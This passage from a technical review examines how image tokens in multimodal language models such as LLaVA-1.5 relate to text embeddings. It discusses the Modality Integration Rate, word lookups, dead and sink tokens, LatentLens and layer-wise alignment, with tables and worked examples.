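| 1,800,000 | 3.206 | 59.8 |

Both columns improve quickly up to about 600,000 examples and then level off. Training loss and perplexity kept falling over the whole range. Perplexity expresses the loss as the number of equally likely next tokens the model is in effect choosing between. Accuracy on benchmark questions with two worked examples in the prompt fluctuated. Maximum mean discrepancy, another standard measure of the distance between two groups, stayed at 0.535 at every data size when the researchers applied it at the language model's input.

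MIR is thus better at showing when more data stops helping. It can't rank the models once their scores level off. Among those models, the one trained on a million examples has the lowest score but almost the lowest MIR.

Two further experiments support using MIR to monitor training. When the team also trained half of the vision encoder and the whole language model in the first stage, benchmark scores kept improving up to 1.8 million examples, and MIR improved with them. When they trained on the same data twice, the loss dropped sharply at the start of the second pass, but neither MIR nor the benchmark scores changed much. Calculating MIR takes about a minute on one A100 processor, whereas LLaVA-1.5's second training stage takes about twenty hours on eight. Even 20 samples give a stable value.

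### Comparing connectors and training choices

Huang and colleagues then varied other parts of the first stage. The scores are averaged over different benchmarks in each group of rows, so they are comparable only within a group.

| What they varied | Setting | MIR | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average caption length | 15 | 3.588 | 63.8 |
| | 49 | 3.442 | 64.0 |
| | 127 | 3.279 | 64.2 |
| | 181 | 3.218 | 64.4 |
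| Learning rate (size of each training step) | 0.003 | 3.575 | 58.7 |
| | 0.001 | 3.182 | 59.5 |
| | 0.0005 | 2.990 | 60.0 |
| | 0.0003 | 2.808 | 60.0 |
| Parts trained with the connector | None | 3.001 | 64.0 |
| | Small added matrices (LoRA, merged) | 2.734 | 64.5 |
| | First half of the language model | 2.705 | 65.9 |
| | Whole language model | 2.656 | 65.9 |
| Connector | Single matrix | 3.454 | 63.6 |
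| | Two-layer perceptron | 3.182 | 63.9 |
| | Four-layer perceptron | 3.446 | 63.7 |
| | Q-Former | 3.673 | 53.7 |

Within each group, models with a lower MIR score at least as high as those with a higher MIR. The two-layer perceptron does best on both MIR and benchmark scores and the Q-Former does worst, in line with the earlier comparisons of connectors. Longer captions help a little, with the largest gains on the MMStar benchmark (33.0 to 35.5) and TextVQA (57.7 to 59.7). This fits Jiang and colleagues' complaint that short captions leave most patches without a matching word.

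But the difference in MIR between two connectors is a poor guide to how much their scores differ. The Q-Former's MIR is 0.22 higher than the single matrix's and its average score is 10 points lower, but the single matrix's MIR is 0.27 higher than the two-layer perceptron's and its score is only 0.3 points lower. Many of the score differences in the table are this small, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so some of the agreement in ranking could be due to chance.

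MIR is even harder to compare between language models, because it depends on how the language model handles image tokens as well as on what the connector produces. With the same connector training recipe, MIR was 2.583 for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and 3.374 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models close the gap better in their early layers.

### MoCa and other ways to narrow the gap

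Language models normalise vectors in every layer with settings learned from text. Huang and colleagues suspected that this holds image tokens back, and added a correction called Modality Calibration (MoCa). At the end of each layer, it changes each image token f to

u · f + v,

where u multiplies each coordinate by its own trained factor and v adds a trained offset. Every layer has its own u and v, which start at one and zero and so change nothing at first. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, MoCa adds 262,144 weights.

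In the one-dimensional example, u = 0.5 and v = −0.5 would change the image tokens' mean from 3 to 1 and their standard deviation from 2 to 1, reducing the distance from 5 to 0. Both training stages adjust u and v through the ordinary loss rather than by minimizing this distance directly.

| Model | MIR without → with MoCa | Average score without → with MoCa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.374 → 3.162 | 59.1 → 60.6 |
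| Mini-Gemini-7B | 2.667 → 2.514 | 62.1 → 63.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.546 → 2.439 | 61.1 → 62.4 |

With MoCa, the two 7-billion-parameter models gain an average of 1.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Nearly half of LLaVA-1.5's gain comes from one of nine benchmarks, MMStar, where its score rose from 30.3 to 36.5. The standard LLaVA-1.5 design has an MIR of 3.182 and an MMStar score of 33.8 in the comparison of connectors, but 3.374 and 30.3 in the MoCa test. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Against the better baseline, MoCa's lead on the eight benchmarks that both tests share falls from 1.5 points to about 1.0, and its reduction in MIR almost disappears. Lowering the learning rate reduced MIR by more than MoCa did.

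Li, Xue and colleagues corrected only the length, adding a normalisation step after the connector that initially gives image tokens the average length of word embeddings. In a LLaVA-1.5 design with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0. The largest gain, 8 points, was on MMLU, an exam with no images, so better vision can't be the whole explanation. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same step lowered scores on two of five image benchmarks by 1.2 and 2.3 points. They traced this to the step's tiny scaling factor, which left almost no training signal for the parts before it. After they compensated for that, all five scores rose by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

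### The score stays the same with unrelated text

Huang and colleagues also calculated MIR for 100 COCO photographs, once with the photographs' own captions and once with news text cut to the same number of tokens, and got similar results. The standard calculation always uses unrelated pairs, since it takes its photographs from TextVQA and its text from news articles.

MIR's formula uses averages and covariances, which describe a group of vectors as a whole and don't record which vector came from which patch. Suppose a faulty connector swapped its vectors for dogs and cats. In a set of photographs with as many dog patches as cat patches, the image tokens would have almost the same average and covariance as before, but the model would mistake dogs for cats and cats for dogs. A low MIR is evidence that image tokens as a group resemble text tokens, but not that the token for a dog resembles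 the model's vectors for "dog".

The researchers present this stability as an advantage. A developer who monitors training wants a score that describes the model and doesn't change with the choice of test images. MIR also stayed steady across four kinds of images, two kinds of text, and images the model had or hadn't seen in training. The argument is sound for monitoring. The caption loss penalises wrong meanings, so in ordinary training the connector's vectors are likely to become more accurate as they become more text-like. This would no longer hold if a developer trained a connector to lower MIR itself, because the connector could then match the shape of the text group without learning what any patch shows.

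### Other measures of the gap

Later researchers have questioned how to treat vector length. *MaLoRA* (2025) scales every vector to length 1 before measuring the distance between the two groups' averages, so its result always lies between 0 and 2. It uses keys, the vectors that other tokens match against in attention, instead of hidden states. A gap can remain even when all vectors have the same length, because the image tokens that Lee and colleagues compared point in similar directions and so have a clear average, while text tokens largely cancel out when averaged.

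Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap No More*, divide the distance between the averages by the typical spread within the groups:

gap = |mean_A − mean_B| / √((σ_A² + σ_B²) / 2).

The one-dimensional example gives 2/√2.5 = 1.26. Multiplying all the vectors by ten leaves this value unchanged but raises an unscaled Fréchet distance from 5 to 500. The paper also argues that a gap at the input persists through every layer when a model uses a separate encoder. Its proof assumes a limit on how much each layer can stretch distances. That limit alone doesn't stop layers from shrinking distances, so the argument allows the gap to narrow without closing. The experiments used DNA sequences and text, not images.

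It is also unclear whether developers should try to close the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* notes that moving the two groups together after training can worsen performance in CLIP-type models. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) treats components that respond to only one kind of input as useful specialisation. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) replaced image tokens with their nearest text embeddings, and the early layers attended more to those positions. They take this as evidence that the initial difference between the groups influences attention. But more attention to a position doesn't mean better answers, and the swap may also have removed detail about the image.

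*TokenSwap* (2026) defines the gap by the model's behaviour, in a way that depends on meaning. It replaces words in a question with images of the same things and measures how much accuracy drops. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points with one image and about 20 with more. Longer inputs don't explain the drop, since lengthening the text alone changed accuracy by no more than one point. The method tests whether a model understands a picture of a dog as well as the word, but it covers the whole model, so a large drop could come from the encoder, the connector or the language model.

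## Matching image tokens to single words

The Modality Integration Rate would hardly change if a connector gave dogs the vectors it should give cats, and vice versa. Detecting this mistake requires comparing individual image tokens with individual words. The simplest way is to measure the cosine similarity between an image token, as it leaves the connector, and the language model's word embeddings.

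Researchers match image tokens to words in two directions. They can pick a word and look for the image tokens most similar to it, or pick an image token and look for the words most similar to it. The two searches can give different answers. Suppose the image tokens on a dog have a cosine similarity of 0.08 with "dog", and the tokens elsewhere in the picture have 0.02. Searching by word finds the dog. But if the dog's tokens also have a similarity of 0.10 with "status", searching by image token returns "status".

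### Finding the patches that match a word

Jiang and colleagues searched by word. They used photographs in which every labelled object comes with a mask, which marks the area the object covers. Their localisation test has four steps for each object:

1. Average the word embeddings of the label's tokens.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and every image token in the picture.
3. Mark the image tokens whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
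4. Divide the area that the marked tokens share with the mask by the total area that the two cover together.

The localisation score averages this ratio over all objects and runs from 0 to 1. If an object covers 40 patches and the test marks 40, 10 of them correctly, the ratio is 10 / (40 + 40 − 10) = 0.14.

| LLaVA-1.5's connector | Localisation score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.065 |
| After connector training (stage one) | 0.142 |
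| After fine-tuning (stage two) | 0.152 |

The score more than doubles with training but stays low, and Jiang and colleagues call the alignment weak and coarse. A connector they trained directly to match labels scored 0.279, so higher scores are possible on this test. The small gain from fine-tuning may partly come from changes in the language model.

A score of 0.142 is hard to judge. Marking the whole picture would give a score equal to the object's share of it, or 0.15 for an object that fills 15 per cent of the frame. Jiang and colleagues don't give the average object size or the rule for setting the threshold, which they describe only as adaptive. The comparison with the untrained connector is more informative than the scores, provided the threshold marks about as many tokens for both connectors.

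They also report the cosine similarity between image tokens and the right label, which was 0.06 for the untrained connector and 0.07 for the trained one. This is compatible with the localisation result, because the localisation score depends on which patches in a picture are closest to the label, and training can improve that ranking without bringing any patch close to the label.

### Writing an image token as a sum of words

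A label such as "TV" leaves out most of what a patch shows, including its colour. Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed that an image token v is approximately a sum of the word embeddings for everything in the patch:

v ≈ α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α_K w_K,

where each w is a word embedding, each α is its weight, and K is small. This is the sparse-sum hypothesis. It extends an older idea about text, that the vector of an ambiguous word is a sum of vectors for its separate senses.

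The hypothesis would be nearly trivial if K could be large. Vicuna has 32,000 word embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, and any vector of 4,096 numbers is an exact weighted sum of 4,096 embeddings, as long as none of those embeddings is a weighted sum of the others.

To find the words, Jiang and colleagues used matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing. It picks the word embedding that has the largest inner product with the image token, subtracts that word's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, television = (1, 0), white = (0, 1) and screen = (0.6, 0.8), and the image token is (3, 1). All three embeddings have length 1, which the subtraction step requires. Their inner products with the token are 3 for television, 1 for white and 2.6 for screen.

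| Round | Vector searched | television | white | screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The first round picks "television" with a weight of 3. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), and the second round picks "white" with a weight of 1. Nothing remains, so the token equals 3 × television + 1 × white.

A search for the two words nearest to the token would have returned "television" and "screen", whose cosine similarities with it are 0.95 and 0.82, compared with 0.32 for "white". Matching pursuit does not select "screen" because most of that word's similarity to the token lay along the "television" direction, which the first round removed.

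However, 2.25 × television + 1.25 × screen also gives exactly (3, 1), so a perfect fit doesn't prove that the token represents whiteness. A real token will have many more such alternatives because the vocabulary has 32,000 words.

Jiang and colleagues support the hypothesis only with images they selected. They explain that no dataset lists every meaning in a patch to score the words against. In their main example, some LLaVA-1.5 tokens on a television yield "TV" and "white", but many other patches yield nothing readable. The appendix shows five rounds of matching pursuit, but on the connector they had trained to match labels. They don't report what share of a token's length the selected words account for, which would be the most direct test of the hypothesis.

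Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *LangBridge*, came to a similar view by following image tokens through training. They looked up the text nearest to each token after 100, 1,000 and 2,000 steps of connector training and in the finished model. In a photograph of apples, one match changed from "numerous" to "five" and another from "Arts" to "Green Apple". In a picture of a sunset with a poem, "We Plat" became "Shakespeare". They concluded that the connector gradually learns to place image tokens near the space spanned by the embeddings of fitting words. The evidence is again illustrative, since they show two pictures and don't count how often the match was right.

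They then built a connector that outputs only weighted sums of word embeddings, and *AlignVLM* (2025) describes another. Such connectors satisfy a version of the hypothesis by design, so they can't show whether ordinary connectors do.

### Looking up the nearest word

The opposite search starts from a patch. It computes the cosine similarity between an image token and every word embedding in the vocabulary, and returns the k most similar words. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) call this lookup EmbedLens in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*. When it is applied at the connector's output, any match must come from the encoder and the connector, because the language model has not yet processed the token.

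Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, found almost no match between image tokens and single words. They trained a model with the LLaVA-1.5 design, using Qwen2.5-3B as the language model, and displayed the nearest words for selected patches. The words had little to do with the pictures and were often strings from computer code, such as "_DM" and "_status". For most patches, the highest cosine similarity with any word was about 0.1. At the language model's output, the same positions often gave fitting words, such as "tail" and "belly" for a cat. They concluded that the language model itself gradually translates image tokens into text.

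A top similarity of 0.1 is roughly what chance would produce. Qwen2.5-3B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√2048, or ±0.022. Among about 150,000 random directions, the best match for any vector would have a similarity about 4.4 times as large, or 0.097. Real word embeddings are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but the nearest word may not be meaningful when its similarity is 0.1.

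Such low similarities are also a problem for the sparse-sum hypothesis. Five word vectors at right angles to one another, each with a similarity of 0.1 to the token, account for only 5 × 0.1² = 5 per cent of its squared length.

Krojer and colleagues ran the same lookup on their nine combinations of three encoders and three frozen language models, using GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 was given the picture, with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five nearest words. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the box, was conceptually related to it, or named something elsewhere in the picture. On 1,020 cases, GPT-5 agreed with human raters at a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

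| Language model | Interpretable image tokens, across encoders and layers |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 34–62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20–50% |
| Qwen2-7B | Under 20% |

The encoders and training data were the same in all three rows, so the language model makes a large difference to the result. The low figure for Qwen2 fits what Kim, Ranjan and colleagues saw in a model of the same family. LatentLens, which Krojer and colleagues propose instead, compares image tokens with words in sentences and finds many more matches.

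### Tokens that are nearly the same in every image

Fan and colleagues found that many image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 don't depend much on the image at all. They ran 10,000 COCO photographs through the model and grouped the image tokens within each photograph, putting tokens together if their cosine similarity with a chosen token was at least 0.9. The largest group held about 30 per cent of the tokens, and its average vector was almost the same from one photograph to the next, with a similarity above 0.98. They sorted the tokens into three kinds:

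- **Sink tokens** are nearly identical across images. Some have extremely long vectors in the last layer of the vision encoder. Others attract a lot of attention inside the language model whatever the question is, and these already look alike when they leave the connector. The nearest words to the two groups are "igh" and "jav".
- **Dead tokens** make up the largest group. Their nearest words are punctuation marks and word fragments, and they receive less than 8 per cent of the attention that text pays to the image.
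- **Alive tokens** are the rest, about 60 per cent, and contain the information specific to the picture.

Fan and colleagues then deleted tokens before they reached the language model. The overall score averages four groups of benchmarks.

| Tokens deleted | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
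| All sink tokens | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many of the other tokens, at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Deleting the dead tokens raised the average score, and nearly all of the rise came from the model's improved ability to locate objects. Deleting the same number of other tokens lowered the average by 2.6 points. Fan and colleagues conclude that about 40 per cent of the tokens, the sinks and the dead tokens together, can be removed without lowering performance, although the table gives scores only for deleting each kind separately.

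*SinkPruner* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts the very long vectors at about 1 per cent of image tokens, or about six of LLaVA-1.5's 576. They come mostly from uniform background such as sky and walls, and are so alike that the researchers average them into a single token. If this figure is comparable with the 40 per cent, most sinks must be of the other kind, which attract attention inside the language model.

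Fan and colleagues traced the dead tokens to the last few layers of the CLIP encoder, not the connector. In those layers, the tokens' vectors grow longer and settle into a fixed direction. They found the same groups in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same encoder, but not in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. The 40 per cent figure therefore applies to LLaVA-1.5 and perhaps other models built on CLIP, but not to image tokens in general.

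"Dead" is also a strong word for a token that only has to pass a similarity threshold of 0.9. Two vectors with that similarity can still differ in 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of their squared length, and that part could carry some information about the image. The similarity of 0.98 between the group averages doesn't rule this out, because the averages of two large groups will be more alike than the individual tokens in them.

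In a follow-up, *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that dead tokens sometimes matter when the model has fewer tokens to work with. They halved the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B using three published selection methods, and tested the effect of protecting one kind of token from deletion. Protecting alive tokens raised scores by an average of 1.1 to 1.3 per cent, depending on the method. Protecting dead tokens made almost no difference for two methods but raised scores by 0.9 per cent for the third, which normally deletes most dead tokens because it keeps the tokens that differ most from one another.

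Kim, Lim and colleagues suggest that dead tokens affect how the remaining tokens attend to one another, since each dead token receives little attention but the group receives a good deal. They don't claim that dead tokens describe the image. The effects are small, and the paper covers only one model.

Fan and colleagues had given each group of tokens a reference word and sorted tokens by their nearest word, so a token nearest to "jav" counted as a sink. The follow-up by Kim, Lim and colleagues also found that this rule labels a substantial portion of sink tokens as alive, because the word nearest to a group's average may not be the nearest to every token in the group.

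The two teams also disagree about where the alive tokens lie. Fan and colleagues described them as clustering near the text embeddings. Kim, Lim and colleagues found that the alive tokens form a cluster clearly apart from text, and that their average vectors for different images have a similarity of 0.86. So even the tokens that vary most between images have much in common. Both teams judged the distance to text from t-SNE plots, which can't measure it reliably.

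### How often the right word turns up

Fan and colleagues also measured how often the lookup finds the correct word, using COCO images, in which each object is marked with a box and a label. They checked whether each image token inside a box retrieved its object's label. Only about 2 per cent did at the language model's input. The share rose quickly over the first layers and settled at around 10 per cent after the seventh.

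This count is strict, so some of the failures are reasonable descriptions of what the patch shows. For example, a token on a dog's ear that retrieves "ear" counts as a failure, and so does a token on the grass in the corner of the dog's box.

The same paper also uses a much looser measure, in which a label counts as recovered if it is among the five words nearest to any image token in the picture. By this measure, Fan and colleagues found that the lookup recovers a substantial share of object labels at the input and in the early layers of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

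The two counts can differ greatly for the same model, because one of an object's tokens can easily match the label when almost none of the others do. If an object covers 50 tokens and each has a 2 per cent chance of retrieving the label, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true figure will be lower.

### Several facts in one patch

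Fan and colleagues also tested how much a single image token can convey. They drew 70 simple images, 30 of a single object and 40 of a short string of characters, sometimes on a coloured background. They scaled each object or string to fit inside one patch and asked the model what it was, what colour it was and how many there were.

The model recognised six of the objects, and for five of those it also got the colour and the number right. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that one token can carry several facts that the language model can separate. This reading is fair for the five cases, but the model failed to recognise the object in most of the pictures.

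The model read characters well when the string was a single entry in its vocabulary. It could read "Fu", "Ty" and even "Jack" from one patch, but accuracy dropped sharply for strings such as "tT" and "gb", which the language model splits into pieces. This suggests that an image token conveys text more easily if the text corresponds to one word embedding.

The model often gave the wrong colour for characters that differed in colour from their background, and its wrong answers tended to match the background colour. In one example, it said that a "9" was green. Recolouring the digit blue did not change the answer, but recolouring the surroundings did. The lookup returned no word related to green for the digit's token at any layer, so the answer must have come at least partly from other tokens.

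That makes the test a weaker measure of what one token contains. Details of the object may already have spread to neighbouring patch embeddings inside the vision encoder. The answers also come from the whole language model, so they show that the model could use the information, but not that the token was near any word embedding.

### Why the verdicts differ

Kim, Ranjan and colleagues say that image tokens are not well aligned with text at the input. Liao, Niu and colleagues say they lie within the text embedding space, and Fan and colleagues call the alive tokens largely "pre-linguistic", meaning that the language model can process them with little further translation. Much of the disagreement comes from the papers using different models and different definitions of a match.

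| Study | Language model | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Ranjan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Top three words fit, for selected patches | Mostly unrelated words |
| Krojer and colleagues | OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2-7B | A judge accepts any of the top five words | From under 20% to 62% of tokens |
| Fan and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Token on an object retrieves its exact label | About 2% of tokens |
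| Fan and colleagues | Several | Exact label in the top five of any token | A substantial share of labels |

Searches that return more words are also more likely to succeed by chance. If each retrieved word had a 5 per cent chance of looking relevant by accident, a search that returns five words would succeed by accident 23 per cent of the time. None of these studies reports how often a judge or reader would accept the nearest words from a different picture, which would show how much of each figure is due to chance.

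Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, took a language model's internal vector for a concept such as "Jupiter" and adjusted an image until its representation pointed in the same direction. For a variety of concepts, the two aligned meaningfully from the first layer. This shows that images matching the text vector exist, but not that the image tokens of an ordinary photograph of Jupiter lie close to the word.

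Two of the teams also tested whether the language model has to process image tokens before it can use them. They trained models in which image tokens could not attend to one another. In Kim, Ranjan and colleagues' tests, this lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 14 points on questions that depend on seeing detail and by 17 on reading text and charts, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost only 4 points on each.

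Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, switching off either the attention among image tokens or the small network that transforms each image token. Scores on general questions fell by less than a point in both cases, but the score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2 in one case and to 50.6 in the other. The paper's main table and appendix assign these two scores to opposite cases. At 7 billion parameters, the two teams' results are more alike than their conclusions, since both models still answered most general questions but lost accuracy on tasks that depend on visual detail.

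## Matching image tokens to text in context, layer by layer

A word's embedding is the same in every sentence, but its hidden states depend on the words before it. An image token might match one of these hidden states even if it resembles no word embedding. Krojer and colleagues built LatentLens to search for such matches, and compared it with two simpler methods, word-embedding lookup and the logit lens.

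### The logit lens

After its last layer, a language model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. This gives each entry a score, called a logit, and the entry with the highest score is the most probable next token. The logit lens applies this last step to hidden states from earlier layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it for text in 2020, and several teams have since used it on image tokens.

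The unembedding matrix suits hidden states from the last layer, so the logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers. It also returns the tokens the model predicts will come next, which may not be what the vector represents. In an image of printed text, LatentLens matched one patch to "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which can both follow "couch".

There is no obvious reason for the logit lens to work on image tokens, because the caption loss covers only the caption and training never rewards a sensible prediction at an image position. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues nevertheless found fitting words at these positions at the model's output. In Krojer and colleagues' nine combinations of encoder and frozen language model, the lens gave fitting words for less than 25 per cent of image tokens in the early layers. The share rose to 60–80 per cent near the output of OLMo-7B,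 but it stayed low in three of the nine combinations.

### How LatentLens works

LatentLens replaces the fixed list of vocabulary entries with a large collection of words in context:

1. Run 2.99 million short phrases through the language model, without any images. The phrases come from Visual Genome, a set of photographs in which people described individual regions.
2. Store the hidden state of each token at eight depths (layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and two near the end), keeping at most 20 contexts for each vocabulary entry.
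3. Take an image token from any layer and compute its cosine similarity with all the stored vectors, whatever depth they come from.
4. Return the five most similar, together with their phrases.

In one example, a patch showing a building matched "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. The word embedding of "stories" is the same whether it means floors or tales, but its hidden state in that phrase reflects the building. Another patch, on a church tower, matched "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower.

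For each language model, preparing the collection takes about two hours on a graphics processor and 26 gigabytes of storage. Searching it then takes 29 milliseconds per image. A random 1 per cent of the collection works nearly as well. In three test combinations, 67 per cent of tokens were interpretable with this sample, against 72 per cent with the whole collection.

GPT-5 judged the matches in the same way as for the word-embedding lookup. Across all three lookups, it agreed with the researchers' ratings in 84 per cent of cases. The researchers gave it only the matched words because, when given whole phrases, it reported connections that weren't there.

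### Most image tokens match something

On average across 15 models and all the layers tested, LatentLens found 68 per cent of image tokens interpretable, compared with 32 per cent for word embeddings and 24 per cent for the logit lens. The 15 models are the nine combinations, in which only the connector was new, and six finished models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The methods differ most where the older ones do worst. For four of the combinations, Krojer and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction to the logit lens at each layer. SigLIP in this table is, like CLIP, an encoder trained on image–text pairs.

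| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

Qwen2 had looked far less aligned than OLMo when measured with word embeddings. With LatentLens the difference disappears, and almost all of the nine combinations score between 60 and 85 per cent at every layer. The finished models vary more. Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B averaged 86 and 78 per cent, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B between 55 and 62, and the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B only 33 to 35. Each point on these curves comes from 100 patches, so the figure for one model at one layer could be off by about ten points either way.

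Some of the 68 per cent is probably due to chance. Every phrase in the collection describes a photograph, so its words are more likely to suit any given photograph than a random vocabulary entry, which may be a fragment of code. One of the researchers' experiments, with OLMo-7B and CLIP, helps to estimate the size of this effect. After 100 of 12,000 training steps, when the connector had learned very little, 12 per cent of image tokens already counted as interpretable.

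In the other experiment they trained the connector to answer only whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture. The share of tokens the judge accepted fell from 72 to 38 per cent, and the accepted matches were the same few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A judge can therefore accept more than a third of the tokens on words that carry almost no information about the patch. The rules also allow words for things elsewhere in the picture, and these made up about 16 per cent of the accepted matches.

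The matches also depend on the random seed used in training. When the researchers retrained the same connector with a different seed, the share of interpretable tokens hardly changed, but on average only half of each token's five nearest words stayed the same. Many of the new words were close in meaning to the ones they replaced. A single retrieved word is therefore weak evidence of what a token contains.

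### Image tokens resemble text from the middle layers

LatentLens also shows which layer's text an image token resembles most, because its collection includes text from eight layers. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input mostly resemble text from the middle layers, usually layer 8 or 16, rather than the first layers, even though the tokens have just entered the model. They call this the "mid-layer leap". With OLMo-7B and SigLIP, most nearest neighbours of the input tokens came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, the nearest neighbours came mainly from layer 16 at every stage of processing. All six finished models showed the leap, though Qwen2-VL-7B's was only to layer 4. The layer numbers are approximate because the collection has no text from between layers 8 and 16.

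Image tokens also change much less than text tokens as they move through the model. In the nine combinations, an image token's cosine similarity with its starting vector often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while a text token's often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. The researchers suggest that the encoder and connector have already combined the pieces of the image and taken account of context, as the early layers do for text.

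Fan and colleagues attribute the small change to the length of the image tokens, since each layer's addition turns a long vector less than a short one. They argue that the connector makes image tokens long so that the tokens pass through the early layers nearly unchanged. To test this, they multiplied LLaVA-1.5's image tokens by 0.01 before the language model received them. The shortened tokens then changed from layer to layer much as text tokens do, and the model became worse at understanding images.

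The first result supports their account of why image tokens change so little. The drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the scaling made the tokens too short. LLaVA-1.5's image tokens have an average length of about 40, so the factor of 0.01 leaves 0.4, less than half the length of its word embeddings. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn such a token by 68 degrees, compared with 43 for a word embedding. The language model had also learned to work with long tokens during fine-tuning, so almost any sudden change would have hurt its performance. When Li, Xue and colleagues shortened image tokens to the length of word embeddings and then trained the model, most of its scores went up.

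Length also can't explain why image tokens resemble middle-layer text at the input, because LatentLens uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. The resemblance plausibly comes from how the connector is trained. Text tokens take most of what they need from the image in the middle layers, so if the early layers barely change the image tokens, the connector can lower the caption loss only by producing vectors that the middle layers can already use.

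Experiments that skip the early layers support this. Fan and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which the image tokens enter the language model at a later layer:

| Entry layer | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 53.3 |
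| 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 52.9 |
| 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |

Inserting the image tokens at layer 4, 5 or 6 barely lowers the average score and improves object localization by two to three points. Scores fall slowly when the tokens enter at layer 8 or later.

Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, did the same without retraining the models. They carried the image tokens unchanged past a range of layers and blocked text tokens from attending to them there. They scaled scores so that the intact model gets 1 and the model with no image gets 0. When image tokens skipped the first six layers, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B stayed above 0.9 on average over six tests. When image tokens skipped five layers at a time, the largest drops came around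 layer 8 for LLaVA, 12 for InternVL2 and 16 for OneVision.

For text-only input, by contrast, skipping only a few early layers lowered scores on language tasks to nearly random levels. Palacios and colleagues attribute this partly to the early layers combining word pieces into words and phrases, a step image tokens don't need.

### Text vectors that match almost every picture

In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues added a correction to their paper. In three of the finished models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B), the share of interpretable image tokens had dropped sharply at some layers. They traced the drops to "hub neighbours", a few text vectors that were nearest to most image tokens regardless of what the picture showed.

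To see how a hub can arise, suppose a dog patch has the image token (10, 1) and a cat patch has (10, −1). The text vectors are (1, 2) for "dog", (1, −2) for "cat" and (4, 0) for "with". The first number is large in both image tokens and in "with", but it doesn't indicate which animal is shown.

| Image token | "dog" | "cat" | "with" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch, as it is | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.995 |
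| Cat patch, as it is | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.995 |
| Dog patch, means subtracted | 0.89 | −0.89 | 0 |
| Cat patch, means subtracted | −0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |

In the first two rows, "with" is the nearest word to both patches. For the last two rows, we subtract the mean image token, (10, 0), from each image token and the mean text vector, (2, 0), from each text vector. The nearest word to each patch is then the correct one.

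The researchers' correction does this for each dimension and also divides by the standard deviation. It computes these statistics separately for image and text vectors, using inputs outside the test. With the correction, the hubs disappeared and between 50 and 80 per cent of image tokens were interpretable at every layer of the three models. The low averages for the two larger models were therefore mostly caused by the measurement method.

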